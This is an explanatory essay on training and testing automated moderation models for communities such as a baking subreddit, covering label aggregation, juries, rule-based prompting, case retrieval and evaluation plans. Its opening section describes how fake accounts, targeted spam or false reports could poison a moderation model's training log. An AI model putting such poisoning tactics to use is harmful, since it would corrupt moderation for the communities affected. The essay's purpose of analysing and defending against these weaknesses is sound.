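Christiano replied that the attack couldn't do much harm on average. Certain learning methods have a regret bound, a guarantee that their total error will be nearly as low as that of the best fixed set of weights. One possible set gives every fake account zero weight, so over time the method should do nearly as well as if it had ignored them. When the moderator checks the recipe and restores it, for instance, the fake accounts lose some of their influence. To regain it, the attacker has to supply more comments that the moderator really would hide.

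Christiano conceded that the attack creates a new incentive. Ordinary spammers want people to click on something, which makes their posts fairly easy to recognise. This attacker only needs comments that are slightly too poor to keep, and could produce many of them. Another objection was that so many poor comments might tire out honest readers, leaving the model with only the fake accounts' votes to learn from. Christiano replied that a forum facing someone with unlimited convincing accounts has to restrict them anyway, such as by charging a small fee or checking identities. He also thought the stakes were low and that existing voting systems were already insecure.

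The guarantee covers total error, but an attacker may care about a single comment. If the forum makes 10,000 good decisions and hides the one post that accuses the attacker of fraud, its average error is low but the attack has succeeded. The commenter made a similar point, that the analysis had left out people who want to be able to hide particular things while the forum otherwise keeps working. Christiano's argument gives some reason to think that this power would be hard to keep, provided the moderator continues to check enough comments.

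A model that reads only the text ignores votes, but an attacker could still influence its training by posting comments. Suppose 100 genuine comments mention a bakery called Olive Street, and all of them stay up. A competitor then posts 300 obvious advertisements that include the name, and Ana rightly removes them all. The removal rate for comments that mention Olive Street is now 75%. A good model should detect other features that the advertisements share, but the competitor can make them less uniform by mixing in insults and off-topic remarks.

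False reports may take even less effort. *The Gray Area* mentions removals whose stated reason was ten or more reports. If a community removes comments on that basis, ten fake accounts could report a harmless comment and get it labeled "remove" without writing anything. The label stays in the log unless a moderator notices the removal and reverses it.

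## Can a model combine the judgements of several moderators?

If the team voted on air fryers, Ben and Cleo would outvote Ana. A developer can build a similar check into a model by collecting judgements from several moderators and choosing a rule for combining them. The same five opinions can lead to either decision, depending on the rule.

### Five moderators and one comment

Suppose Dev and Ella have joined the team. A beginner posts a photo of a collapsed loaf, and someone replies, "Brave of you to share this." Each moderator judges the reply separately. Ana and Ben would remove it, and Cleo, Dev and Ella would approve it.

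The simplest rule is to use the majority's answer as the label, here "approve". This works well against random mistakes. If each moderator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But the label doesn't show that the vote was close, and moderators who are regularly outvoted have no influence on the model. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes silence minority views on subjective questions such as toxicity. A developer can preserve some of the disagreement by training on the share of moderators who would remove the comment, here 0.4.

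A second approach gives more weight to reliable moderators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their problem was that several doctors might record the same patient's history differently. For a moderation team, the procedure would be:

1. Give every comment the majority's label.
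2. Treat those labels as correct, and count how often each moderator removes the comments labelled "remove" and the comments labelled "approve".
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each comment deserves removal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose the rates settle at these values:

| Moderators | Remove comments that deserve it | Remove comments that don't |
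|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 90% | 10% |
| Cleo, Dev and Ella | 40% | 10% |

Ana is nine times as likely to remove a comment that deserves it as one that doesn't, so her vote is strong evidence. Cleo approves 60% of the comments that deserve removal and 90% of the others, so her approval only multiplies the odds of deserving removal by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. If half of all the comments deserve removal, the odds for this one are

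9 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 24 to 1

That is a probability of 96%, so the method overrules the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a similar case with three people, where the majority's answer has only an 11% chance of being right. They also point out that a biased person's answers can still be very informative, because the method adjusts for the bias. But a moderator who removes 90% of both good and bad content has no influence on the result.

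Dawid and Skene's method can be worth the extra calculation. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which five workers labelled each product. The majority was right 87.3% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method was right 94.4% of the time. Two of the twelve simulated workers were wrong more often than right, and replacing them with mediocre ones reduced the method's lead to 3.0–3.5 points. The lead was larger, at 8.7–10.8 points, when workers' error rates depended on the right answer, as Cleo's do. These gains may not carry over fully to moderation, because a sarcastic reply, unlike a product, may have no correct category.

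Both methods need several moderators to judge the same comments, and a log usually has one decision for each. A third approach avoids this by predicting each moderator separately. The model trains on comments together with the name of whoever decided them, then predicts how all five would decide a new one. The team still has to choose whose predictions count. If the model predicts all five votes correctly, these are the results:

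| Method | Decision on "Brave of you to share this" |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Approve, 3 to 2 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Remove, with 96% probability |
| Separate predictions, all five moderators | Approve, 3 to 2 |
| Separate predictions, panel of Ana, Ben and Cleo | Remove, 2 to 1 |

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each comment has one right answer, which moderators sometimes get wrong. Discounting Cleo's approvals makes sense if she approves sarcastic comments because she misses the sarcasm. But if she approves them because she thinks adults can cope with a little sarcasm, the method treats her opinion as a mistake.

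### When a reliability estimate punishes a correct minority

Suppose instead that all five moderators are equally careful, but Dev and Ella have coeliac disease and can't eat gluten. They recognise that a running joke mocks people with the disease, which breaks the rules. The other three don't get the joke and approve it every time.

The team judges 400 comments: 100 obvious insults, 200 harmless comments and 100 of these jokes. Each moderator is right 90% of the time on the insults and harmless comments. The majority labels the jokes "approve", so 300 comments count as acceptable. Dev removes 20 harmless comments and all 100 jokes, so Dev seems to remove 40% of acceptable comments. Each of the other three seems to remove only about 7%.

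With these rates, the method gives a joke that Dev and Ella remove and the others approve about a 0.2% chance of deserving removal. Repeating the steps won't help, because the method now assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong answer. Dev and Ella also lose influence over everything else. A removal by either should multiply the odds that removal is deserved by nine, but now multiplies them by only 2.25.

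This can happen whenever most of the team makes the same mistake about a kind of comment. The method assumes that moderators' mistakes are independent, so it treats the three matching approvals as strong evidence. The same reasoning would correctly discount Ana's removals of comments about air fryers. The method can't tell from the votes alone whether moderators in the minority have a private dislike or understand something their colleagues don't. The team could find out by asking Dev and Ella to explain the joke.

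### Choosing a jury

A team that knows about the problem could give Dev and Ella more say over jokes about gluten. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that allows this sort of choice. They trained it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4.

The system combines a language model with a recommender, the kind of software that predicts how a viewer will rate a film. It learns from the comment's text, the rater's identity and details such as the rater's gender, race and politics. A community then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages, and a comment that scores 1 or more counts as toxic. The makeup of the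 jury can also vary by topic.

The system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that made the same prediction for every rater. A version given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier's average error was particularly high for Black raters, at 1.12, and the new system reduced it to 0.65.

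Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied. Using these juries changed 13.6% of decisions on average. The comments whose decisions changed were somewhat more divisive, with two random raters disagreeing on them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

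The 14% is often cited as evidence that the choice of jurors matters, but it may overstate the effect of that choice. The researchers compared the juries with the standard classifier, which is a different and less accurate model, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. A fairer comparison would use the same system for that jury and the new one. The study also didn't test whether the new decisions were better.

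Someone still has to choose the jury, and a moderator who enjoys jokes about coeliacs could leave Dev and Ella off it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, and they recommend publishing each jury's composition so that people can object.

### Sending disagreements to a real panel

*Venire* (preprint 2024, published October 2025) predicts how individual moderators would decide and uses those predictions to choose when the moderators themselves should vote. Its developers added a marker to each comment identifying the moderator and fine-tuned BERT to predict that moderator's decision. They used 3,369 logged decisions for training and 481 for validation, all about r/changemyview's rule against rudeness.

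On 200 other comments, the model's accuracy was 75% and its AUC was 0.84, which is respectable for such a small log. But moderators choose which cases to handle, so a test on logged decisions can't show how well the model predicts what the rest of the team would have done.

The tool recommends a panel, whose majority decides the case, when the model predicts that less than 70% of the team will agree. It also warns a moderator who declines to start a panel if the model predicts that at least 80% of the team will disagree with the decision.

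The developers used a simulation to estimate the effect on consistency. One person judged each comment, and the model selected some for a second opinion. If the first two people disagreed, a third broke the tie. The developers then checked how often the result matched the majority of everyone who had judged the comment.

They first used the same toxicity ratings as Gordon and colleagues. Using panels for just over 30% of comments gave about the same consistency as using them for all comments. For a more realistic test, they hired Reddit users to apply the rudeness rule and trained the model on 3,280 comments, each with one label, as in a moderation log. In this test, panels were needed for about 60% of comments.

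A panel adds one review if the first two people agree and two if they don't. For every 100 comments, panels would therefore add 100–200 reviews if used on all of them, 30–60 if used on 30%, and 60–120 if used on 60%. Even using panels on 60% of comments could more than double the work of a team that now reviews each comment once.

Sending the most divisive comments to a panel barely improved consistency. Selecting comments on which the first moderator's decision conflicted with the predicted majority worked much better. Suppose 55% of a large team would remove a joke. One random moderator matches the majority 55% of the time, and a panel of three only 57%. But if 90% would remove a comment and the first moderator approves it, there is an 81% chance that the next two will both vote to remove it. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) similarly reports that human disagreement and the risk of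 a bad decision are almost unrelated, and that they call for opposite signals when deciding what to send to a person.

Divisive cases may still be worth discussing, because the team might clarify a rule. In the developers' first interviews, six of the eight moderators thought the model could reveal disagreements they were missing, and five worried about workload. One said that if an answer takes three days, the decision no longer matters because the post is old.

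Six moderators, most of whom had taken part in those interviews, later tried the tool for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/changemyview. Five said the predictions affected whether they started a panel, and four used the model's agreement as a reason not to start one. Five found the tool helpful for learning the job. Three said the tool didn't change their view of whether to remove a comment, but another said that when unsure, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". A moderator who does that could miss a disagreement that the model was supposed to reveal.

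*Venire* is therefore fairly good evidence that predictions can direct moderators' attention better than choosing cases at random. Its evidence on consistency and workload comes from simulations with people who weren't moderators, and the developers hadn't yet tested the tool in a live community.

### Simulated moderators who disagree too little

A cheaper option would be to count only the moderators' predicted votes. *Whose Judgments Count?* (September 2026) gives a reason for caution. Chen and Lee's 501,540 removal decisions came from 16,221 Americans and are part of the collection Gordon and colleagues used.

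The respondents' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14. This measure compares how often people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

α = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed rate of agreement, and C is the rate expected if everyone drew their answers at random from the overall mix. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose Ana and Ben both approve 90 of 100 comments, and only one of them approves each of the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, but never on a removal. Removals make up 5% of their answers, so C is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and alpha is about −0.05.

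In Chen and Lee's data, about 15% of the judgements were removals, so chance agreement would be about 74%. An alpha of 0.14 therefore means that two respondents agreed about 78% of the time. Moderators who share rules should agree more often, especially since this collection deliberately included many divisive comments.

Chen and Lee's model predicted individual decisions with an AUC of 0.84 and reproduced each group's average removal rate to within about one percentage point. But on the most toxic comments, the gaps it predicted between groups were about half as large as the real ones. Chen and Lee tried six other designs, and none fixed this. They think a comment's text and a person's details don't contain enough information to predict how toxic that person will find the comment.

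A simulated panel would therefore understate how much its membership matters. Suppose moderators with coeliac disease would remove 70% of the nastiest jokes about gluten, and other moderators would remove 50%. A model that halves the gap might predict 65% and 55%. If the votes are independent, majorities of five would remove these shares:

| Panel | Real moderators | Simulated moderators |
|---|---|---|
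| Five with coeliac disease | 84% | 76% |
| Five without | 50% | 59% |

Replacing one panel with the other changes the real removal rate by 34 points, but the simulated rate by only 17. Adding more simulated jurors wouldn't correct this, because their predictions all err in the same direction.

Chen and Lee adjusted the predictions to match how often each group removed comments at each level of toxicity. This recovered 69–81% of the real gaps on the most toxic comments. The adjustment needs many judgements from each group, which a team with one coeliac moderator can't supply.

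Who was in the pool mattered even when the researchers used people's recorded decisions. In one simulation, removals reduced the average toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when 10% of the moderators were men, but by 12% when 90% were men. Majority voting didn't solve the problem. With panels of five, which relied partly on predicted votes, Black respondents benefited less than White respondents until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

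### Shared biases and short records

Like averaging, voting can't correct a bias that the whole team shares. If all five moderators disliked air fryers, Dawid and Skene's method would even rate all five as highly reliable.

Voting can even enlarge a shared bias. Suppose each moderator has the ten-point political bias described earlier, removing 55% of opposing comments and 45% of friendly ones. If five moderators vote independently, the majority removes about 59% of opposing comments and 41% of friendly ones, so the gap grows to about 19 points. With 21 moderators, it would be about 36 points. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this can happen. When biases point the same way, the paper's upper limit on the majority's bias grows roughly with the square root of the number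 of voters.

Recruiting people with different views should help more than recruiting more people who agree. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers decided which tweets were political. When one "yes" was enough to label a tweet political, politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of being right as uniform teams. But these teams reportedly caught only 35–41% of political tweets, compared with 67–69% for individuals. This is hard to explain, because under this rule a team catches every tweet that any member catches. The result is therefore weak support for mixed teams.

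Modelling individual moderators also fails when some of them have made too few decisions. If Ella has made ten logged decisions and removed five comments, her long-run removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The model has to rely on patterns from other moderators, and in this subreddit most of the log comes from Ana. Ella's predicted vote may then mostly repeat Ana's, making the panel seem to agree when the real team wouldn't. Even a long record doesn't help if it covers the wrong cases. For example, a thousand decisions by Ben about spam reveal very little about his view of sarcasm.

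Gordon and colleagues' system will not form a jury if the data include too few people from a requested group. A moderation team could also leave out any moderator whose predicted judgements it hasn't been able to check, or ask Ella to judge a set of old comments before including her.

A language model can also simulate several moderators without using any log. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of one model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They combined the copies' votes with a measure of how similar their stated reasons were. On 1,000 comments, the combined measure had a correlation of 0.41 with human disagreement, compared with 0.34 for a measure based on the votes alone. The copies may share blind spots because they are the same model. Such a panel could help a new team find comments to discuss, but it contains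 no information about how Ella would vote.

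## Do written rules or past cases work better than training on actions?

A language model can also moderate without any record of how Ana or her colleagues have voted. A developer gives it a prompt containing the subreddit's description, its rules and the new comment, and asks whether the comment breaks a rule. The model relies on what it learned about language and people in earlier training, so even a new subreddit with an empty log can use this method.

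*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) used a prompt that asked for a yes or no, the text and numbers of any broken rules, a severity score from 1 to 5 and an explanation. For "Have you considered buying bread?", the answer might be yes, Rule 2, a score of 3 and a sentence about discouraging beginners. If Ana's team later decides that gentle teasing is fine, it can add that to Rule 2, and the change will apply from the next comment.

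When a rule is vague, such as "be kind to beginners", the model interprets it using the idea of kindness it learned in its original training, which may not match Ana's or anyone else's in the subreddit.

### What the 2024 studies found

Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 95 subreddits, using 500 comments from each that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that had stayed up. Median accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall 40%. The model's removals usually matched the moderators', but it missed most of what they had removed. The researchers downloaded the subreddits' rules for their study, so many rules may have been years newer than the comments, which could have lowered the scores.

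Results varied a lot between communities. Accuracy was 82% on r/movies but only 38% on r/askscience, which the researchers describe as worse than a coin toss. The 38% figure is odd because the reported precision of 87% and recall of 11% would give an accuracy of about 55% on a balanced sample. To get 38%, about two-thirds of the sample would have to be removals. Either way, the model left up nearly nine in ten of the r/askscience comments that moderators had removed.

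The researchers also ran a more realistic test in late 2023, on new comments from 62 of the subreddits. Moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. The model's precision fell to 6.2% and its average recall to 29%. Its accuracy rose to 90%, but a program that removed nothing would have scored about 98%. As in the Crossmod test, moderators might have agreed with the model on some of the extra comments it flagged if they had seen them. The researchers checked the model's errors on r/worldnews and agreed with it on 48% of the comments it had flagged but moderators had left up.

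Missing context caused many of the mistakes. In one experiment, the model corrected 35% of its errors when it was also given the message each comment replied to. But the experiment included only comments the model had got wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct decisions the extra context would have made wrong.

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 744 posts. The model caught 43.1% of the posts that broke a rule and passed 92.3% of the acceptable ones. These scores don't measure agreement with moderators, because the researchers couldn't get removed posts from Reddit. Of the 144 violations, they wrote 47 themselves, produced 61 with ChatGPT and found 36 by reading new posts. They avoided violations that a keyword filter would catch.

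The model recognised forbidden homework questions when they contained words such as "assignment", and forbidden hypothetical questions when they were phrased as "what if". The rules of r/changemyview require people to defend an opinion of their own, but the model missed a post whose author described a friend's opinion instead. It also couldn't apply a rule against repeating recent questions, because the prompt didn't include recent posts.

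GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would understand these posts much better, but it would still lack any information the developer left out of the prompt.

### Training a model to follow any policy

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model, Gemma 2 9B, rely on the written policy instead of its own ideas by fine-tuning it on policies that contradict each other. The resulting model receives a policy and a text, and returns a single digit indicating whether the text complies.

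Suppose the training data include "Only an idiot would use cold butter" under five policies. Two ban insults, and three ban only threats. A model that ignores the policy has to give the same answer each time, so it is right at most three times out of five. More generally, if k of m policies ban a comment, the best accuracy without using the policy is

max(k, m − k) / m

To do better, the model has to use the policy's text. The researchers wrote five versions of a policy, from very permissive to very strict, for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales. For some subjects they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups.

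This works only if the policies are clear. To find vague wording, the researchers had another language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. They then used a GPT-4-based tool to label the same texts under both versions, and read the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 above 0.9.

Ana's team could use this method. If "be kind to beginners" and "don't discourage people who are new to baking" lead to different decisions on the bread joke, the rule probably needs an example or an exception. But two versions of a rule can always lead to the same decisions and still not describe what Ana does. The researchers also excluded policies that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and moderators often have to judge both.

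CoPE's published F1 scores range from 73% for harassment to 91% for hate speech, compared with 30% and 87% for GPT-4o. On an outside hate-speech dataset, both models scored 84%. The automated tool produced most of the other labels, with corrections by the researchers, so the scores measure how well CoPE applies a written policy, not how well it matches moderators' decisions. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that released the model. CoPE gives no reasons for its decisions, and Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it only in English.

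### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub tool is designed to judge content by the intent of a subreddit's rules, according to the company's description quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026). Moderators choose which rules it enforces and can preview the results and read logs of what it did. Over 700 communities had tested it by August 2026.

*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on. When the article was published, new subreddits could already use the tool, but Reddit said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

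According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit wants Rules Hub and related tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, while AutoModerator keeps its other functions. Some moderators object. The design company ZURB quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. This is one person's experience, but it fits the results of *LLM-Mod*, since a rule about repeated questions or how often people may post can't be applied from the text alone.

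Neither Horne nor Hutchinson gives an accuracy figure for Rules Hub or mentions it learning from moderators' past decisions. Those decisions could still influence it indirectly, because moderators may reword a rule until its results on old posts look right to them. If Ana does this alone, she might notice that comments about air fryers stay up and add "baked in a proper oven" to the rules.

### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

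*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, from September 2026, compares written instructions with examples of past decisions. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky in four groups of 1,000:

- random posts
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as violations
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled those violations
- posts by verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities.

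Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe, and a third settled any disagreement.

The full instructions were about 3,000 words long and included definitions of each violation, the reasons behind the policy and detailed rules for applying it. Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules that its human moderators use, so the researchers used those of Hive, whose software labels some violations automatically. The detailed rules roughly halved how often models flagged posts.

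In the other condition, the models received ten examples of each kind of violation, taken from the service's past decisions, and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the violations in three ways:

- **Random:** ten posts drawn at random from those with a given label.
- **Prototypical:** the ten posts closest in meaning to the average post with that label.
- **Contextual:** the ten posts with that label that most resembled the new post.

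Prototypical examples worked best and contextual ones worst, which is surprising because contextual examples resemble the post being judged and ought to be the most relevant. One possible reason is that all of the contextual examples were violations. The model would see a harmless joke alongside dozens of similar posts that broke the rules, while the ten safe posts might have nothing in common with it. Consistent with this, the models flagged too many posts as rude.

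These are the results on random posts, with the full instructions or with prototypical examples:

| Model | Precision, instructions | Recall, instructions | Precision, examples | Recall, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Gemini, the best model, performed about the same with rules or examples. The other two caught more violations with examples but also flagged more harmless posts. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so recall was measured on about 27 posts, and Gemma's improvement from 0.67 to 0.92 means it caught six or seven more of them.

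Examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and made GPT-5.6 cost 32 times as much, largely because the prompts contained so many images. The differences would probably be smaller in a subreddit where people mostly post text.

Bluesky's own service had a precision of 1.00 on the random posts but a recall of 0.12. It had flagged about three posts, all unsafe, and missed more than twenty other unsafe posts. The lack of a label therefore did not mean that the service had approved a post. The researchers considered 34.6% of the unlabelled posts that resembled known violations to be unsafe. If a developer used unlabelled posts as acceptable examples, few labels would be wrong overall, but about a third would be wrong among the posts that resemble violations, where a model most needs good examples.

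The study also tested Shieldstral, which, like CoPE, is a model trained to accept different policies. With Bluesky's policy, it caught 96% of the unsafe posts in the random sample, but its precision was only 7% because it flagged about a third of all posts. CoPE may do better, but this result is a good reason to test any such model on ordinary posts.

All these scores measure agreement with the researchers, who were not Bluesky moderators. They are evidence that current models can apply a long written policy roughly as a careful reader would.

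### Letting past cases vote

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system in which past cases make the decision. The system, which also appeared under the name *Case as Judge*, works in three steps:

1. A language model called NoteCap summarises the new post, quoting the phrases most likely to matter.
2. A second model turns the summary into numbers, which the system uses to retrieve the 16 most similar past cases.
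3. Each case that is similar enough casts one vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.

Each case has its own threshold for "similar enough". If sᵢ is the similarity between the new post and case i, and τᵢ is that case's threshold, the case votes only when

sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

Cases with subtle offences get higher thresholds, so they affect only very similar posts. If two labels get the same number of votes, the one whose cases are more similar to the post on average wins. If no case qualifies, a person decides.

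Suppose Ana's subreddit uses a smaller version that retrieves five cases, and someone writes, "I baked this focaccia in my air fryer."

| Past comment | Decided by | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Air fryer focaccia, twelve minutes." | Ana | Remove | 0.92 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "My air fryer makes great rolls." | Ana | Remove | 0.89 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "Tried baguettes in the air fryer." | Ana | Remove | 0.86 | 0.80 | Yes |
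| "I baked this focaccia for my mum." | Cleo | Approve | 0.84 | 0.80 | Yes |
| "Is an air fryer worth the money?" | Ben | Approve | 0.74 | 0.80 | No |

The system removes the comment by three votes to one.

Lu and colleagues work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, or collaborate with people who do. They tested the system on 50,000 of its posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The researchers then revised the policy by adding exemptions, for example for factual posts about one person that don't generalise to a whole gender. This changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. These are the average scores across the four levels:

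| Method | Precision, original policy | Recall, original policy | Precision, revised policy | Recall, revised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 50% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77% | 77% | 65% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 85% | 84% | 83% | 83% |

Under the original policy, both methods that used past decisions did far better than the written policy alone, and CaseLaw did better than fine-tuning. The results for the revised policy are less convincing because the researchers updated the labels in CaseLaw's library but don't mention retraining the fine-tuned model. If they didn't, that model's lower score mostly reflects outdated training. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels, and a developer could have used the same labels to retrain the fine-tuned model.

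A small community would struggle to build such a library. CaseLaw's macro-F1 was 84% with 40,000 cases but 72% with 5,000 and 64% with 1,000. It also fell to 69% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to about 70% when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. A moderation log is likely to have both problems, since some kinds of decision are much more common than others and spammers repeat themselves. Training NoteCap took 100,000 annotated posts, although general-purpose models did its job almost as well.

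### Finding and deleting a wrong precedent

If Ben thinks the focaccia comment should have stayed up, he can delete or relabel a case that counted toward removing it, and the correction takes effect immediately. But one deletion may not be enough. If Ana has removed 50 comments about air fryers and Ben deletes one of those cases, the system retrieves the next most similar case, which is probably another of hers, so he needs to find them all. Lu and colleagues recommend searching the library by keyword as well as by meaning, then having moderators review the results and keeping a record of every change. A search for "air fryer" would find most of Ana's cases, but a bias against a certain tone of voice would be much harder to search for.

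Ben also has to notice the mistake. All three removals came from Ana, although the vote looks like a judgement by several people. Retrieving 16 cases instead of five might only add more of her decisions. CaseLaw's records include a label and the reason for it but not who made the decision, so a community would have to add that field to see that the removals came from one person.

The quality checks wouldn't necessarily catch the bias either. Before adding a batch of new cases to the library, moderators review a sample and require at least 95% of the labels to match their own judgement. Ana's removals will pass if she reviews the sample herself. They might also pass if Ben reviews it, because a batch with 4% air-fryer comments could meet the requirement even if he disagreed with the label on every one.

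### How the approaches compare

| | Written rules | Retrieved cases | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with moderators' practice | Good where the rules describe it | Good where there are similar cases | Good where the log has a clear pattern |
| Correcting a mistake | Edit the rule | Relabel or delete cases | Correct the labels and retrain |
| What moderators can inspect | The rules and the model's explanation | The cases that voted | The training data and a score |
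| Where one person's bias can enter | The wording of the rules | The labels and the choice of cases | The labels |

The evidence is mixed on which approach best matches practice. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, small fine-tuned models beat larger models working from rules, particularly in communities with unusual standards. On Xiaohongshu, CaseLaw beat both fine-tuning and rules. On Bluesky, instructions and examples worked equally well for the best model. The difference may come from how much the rules leave out. The Bluesky models had 3,000 words of instructions and about a hundred examples, whereas CaseLaw had 40,000 cases on a subject where hostility is often only implied. Xiaohongshu's moderators had also labelled and checked those cases for the purpose, so cases and fine-tuning would probably both have less of an advantage over rules with an ordinary moderation log.

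A subreddit with very short rules is a harder test for a rule-based model. On r/Games, for example, the model would probably leave up criticism of game companies, which Kim and colleagues found moderators often removed. That would be a failure only if the moderators were following an unwritten policy and not just their own preferences.

Rules are the easiest to correct, but an edit can have side effects. If Ana's team adds "sarcasm is allowed" to keep one joke up, the model may start approving sarcastic replies that everyone wanted removed. Relabelling a past case affects only posts that resemble it. Retraining is the slowest way to correct the model, and the developer can't be sure that correcting a few labels will change the decision.

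Explanations can make a rule-based model look more transparent than it is. The Bluesky researchers asked models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions, and Gemma never cited about half of the 177 rules. A model may also cite rules that it didn't use to decide. In *LLM-Mod*, the model called a joke discriminatory and explained why, then withdrew its objection when a researcher replied that the joke was harmless. CaseLaw's votes are better evidence of how it reached a decision, because they determine the result. But the numbers it uses to measure how similar two posts are are as hard to interpret as anything in a fine-tuned model.

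Written rules don't remove one person's bias if that person writes them. If Ana writes that all bread must come from a proper oven, a model following that rule will remove every air-fryer comment, much as a model trained on her log would. But Ben can read the rule and object before it affects anyone. A vague rule is harder to challenge. If Ana wrote "keep posts relevant to real baking", Ben might agree without realising what she meant by "real".

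A vague rule also gives the model's biases more influence. On r/worldnews, GPT-3.5 flagged a comment as hate speech although its author was defending Jewish people against a stereotype. Every community that uses the same model could see the same mistake, even if its moderators would never have made it.

A community can also use rules and cases together, as Mazzoni and Failla did. If the rules allow air fryers but the most similar cases are all removals, anyone who reads both can see the conflict, and the team can decide whether to change the rule or the labels.

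## How should a community test an automated moderator before letting it act?

In 2024, Domen, a moderator of r/NixOS, the subreddit for a Linux-based operating system, tried out Watchdog, a tool that looked for violations of the community's code of conduct. In *Automating Moderation on Reddit*, a thread on the NixOS forum, Domen explained that moderating had taken an emotional toll and came with bias. Watchdog replied to offending comments with a warning and messaged the moderators. It enforced a written code, and nothing in the thread suggests that anyone trained it on the moderators' past decisions, but a model trained that way would need the same kind of test.

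People edited half of the posts that got a warning, according to preliminary figures in *Automating Moderation on Reddit*. One participant called this a success, and another replied that it's easy to call anything a success if you haven't defined success beforehand. Domen had asked for criteria, and someone had suggested accuracy, how long bad posts stayed up, and how much people complained. But the group doesn't seem to have chosen any of these before the tool went live.

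The 50% is hard to interpret. Someone who gets a warning about a harmless joke may edit it just to avoid trouble, so a false alarm can count as a success. The tool did raise false alarms, mostly about irony and swearing. The figure also leaves out any violations the tool missed, and nobody knows how many people would have edited their posts without a warning.

### Deciding what counts as success

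A team should write down what it will measure, and which results would make it give up on the model, before it has results to defend. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, did much of this for Automoderator, a tool that undoes edits that are probably vandalism. Automoderator closely resembles a model trained on moderator actions, because it predicts how likely people are to revert an edit. *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* (Lo and Walton, 2024) describes how the foundation published the project's goals and main measures and invited volunteers to comment on them.

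Wikimedia's *Baseline*, a planning note, set a precision target of 90% and left the recall target open. At 90% precision, one reversal in ten is wrong. That may be tolerable on a wiki, where other people can restore the edit, but it would be a high error rate for a subreddit where a beginner's first comment vanishes.

The note also proposed measuring how often other people undo human patrollers' reversals, as a baseline for the tool. That is sensible, but it probably makes the humans look more accurate than they are because, as on Reddit, a decision that nobody undid may never have been checked. A fairer comparison would include some of the moderators' own removals in the test and judge them the same way as the model's.

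A test plan should also define failure. In its plan for testing Peacock Check, a tool that warns Wikipedia's writers about promotional wording, Wikimedia listed signs of trouble, such as more people abandoning their edits, and prepared a table of scenarios with a plan of action for each. Ana's team could do the same on a single page. For example, the team might decide to let the model remove comments by itself if fewer than 1% of its removals are wrongful, use it only to sort the queue if the share is between 1% and 10%, and drop it if the share is higher.

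### Running the model without letting it act

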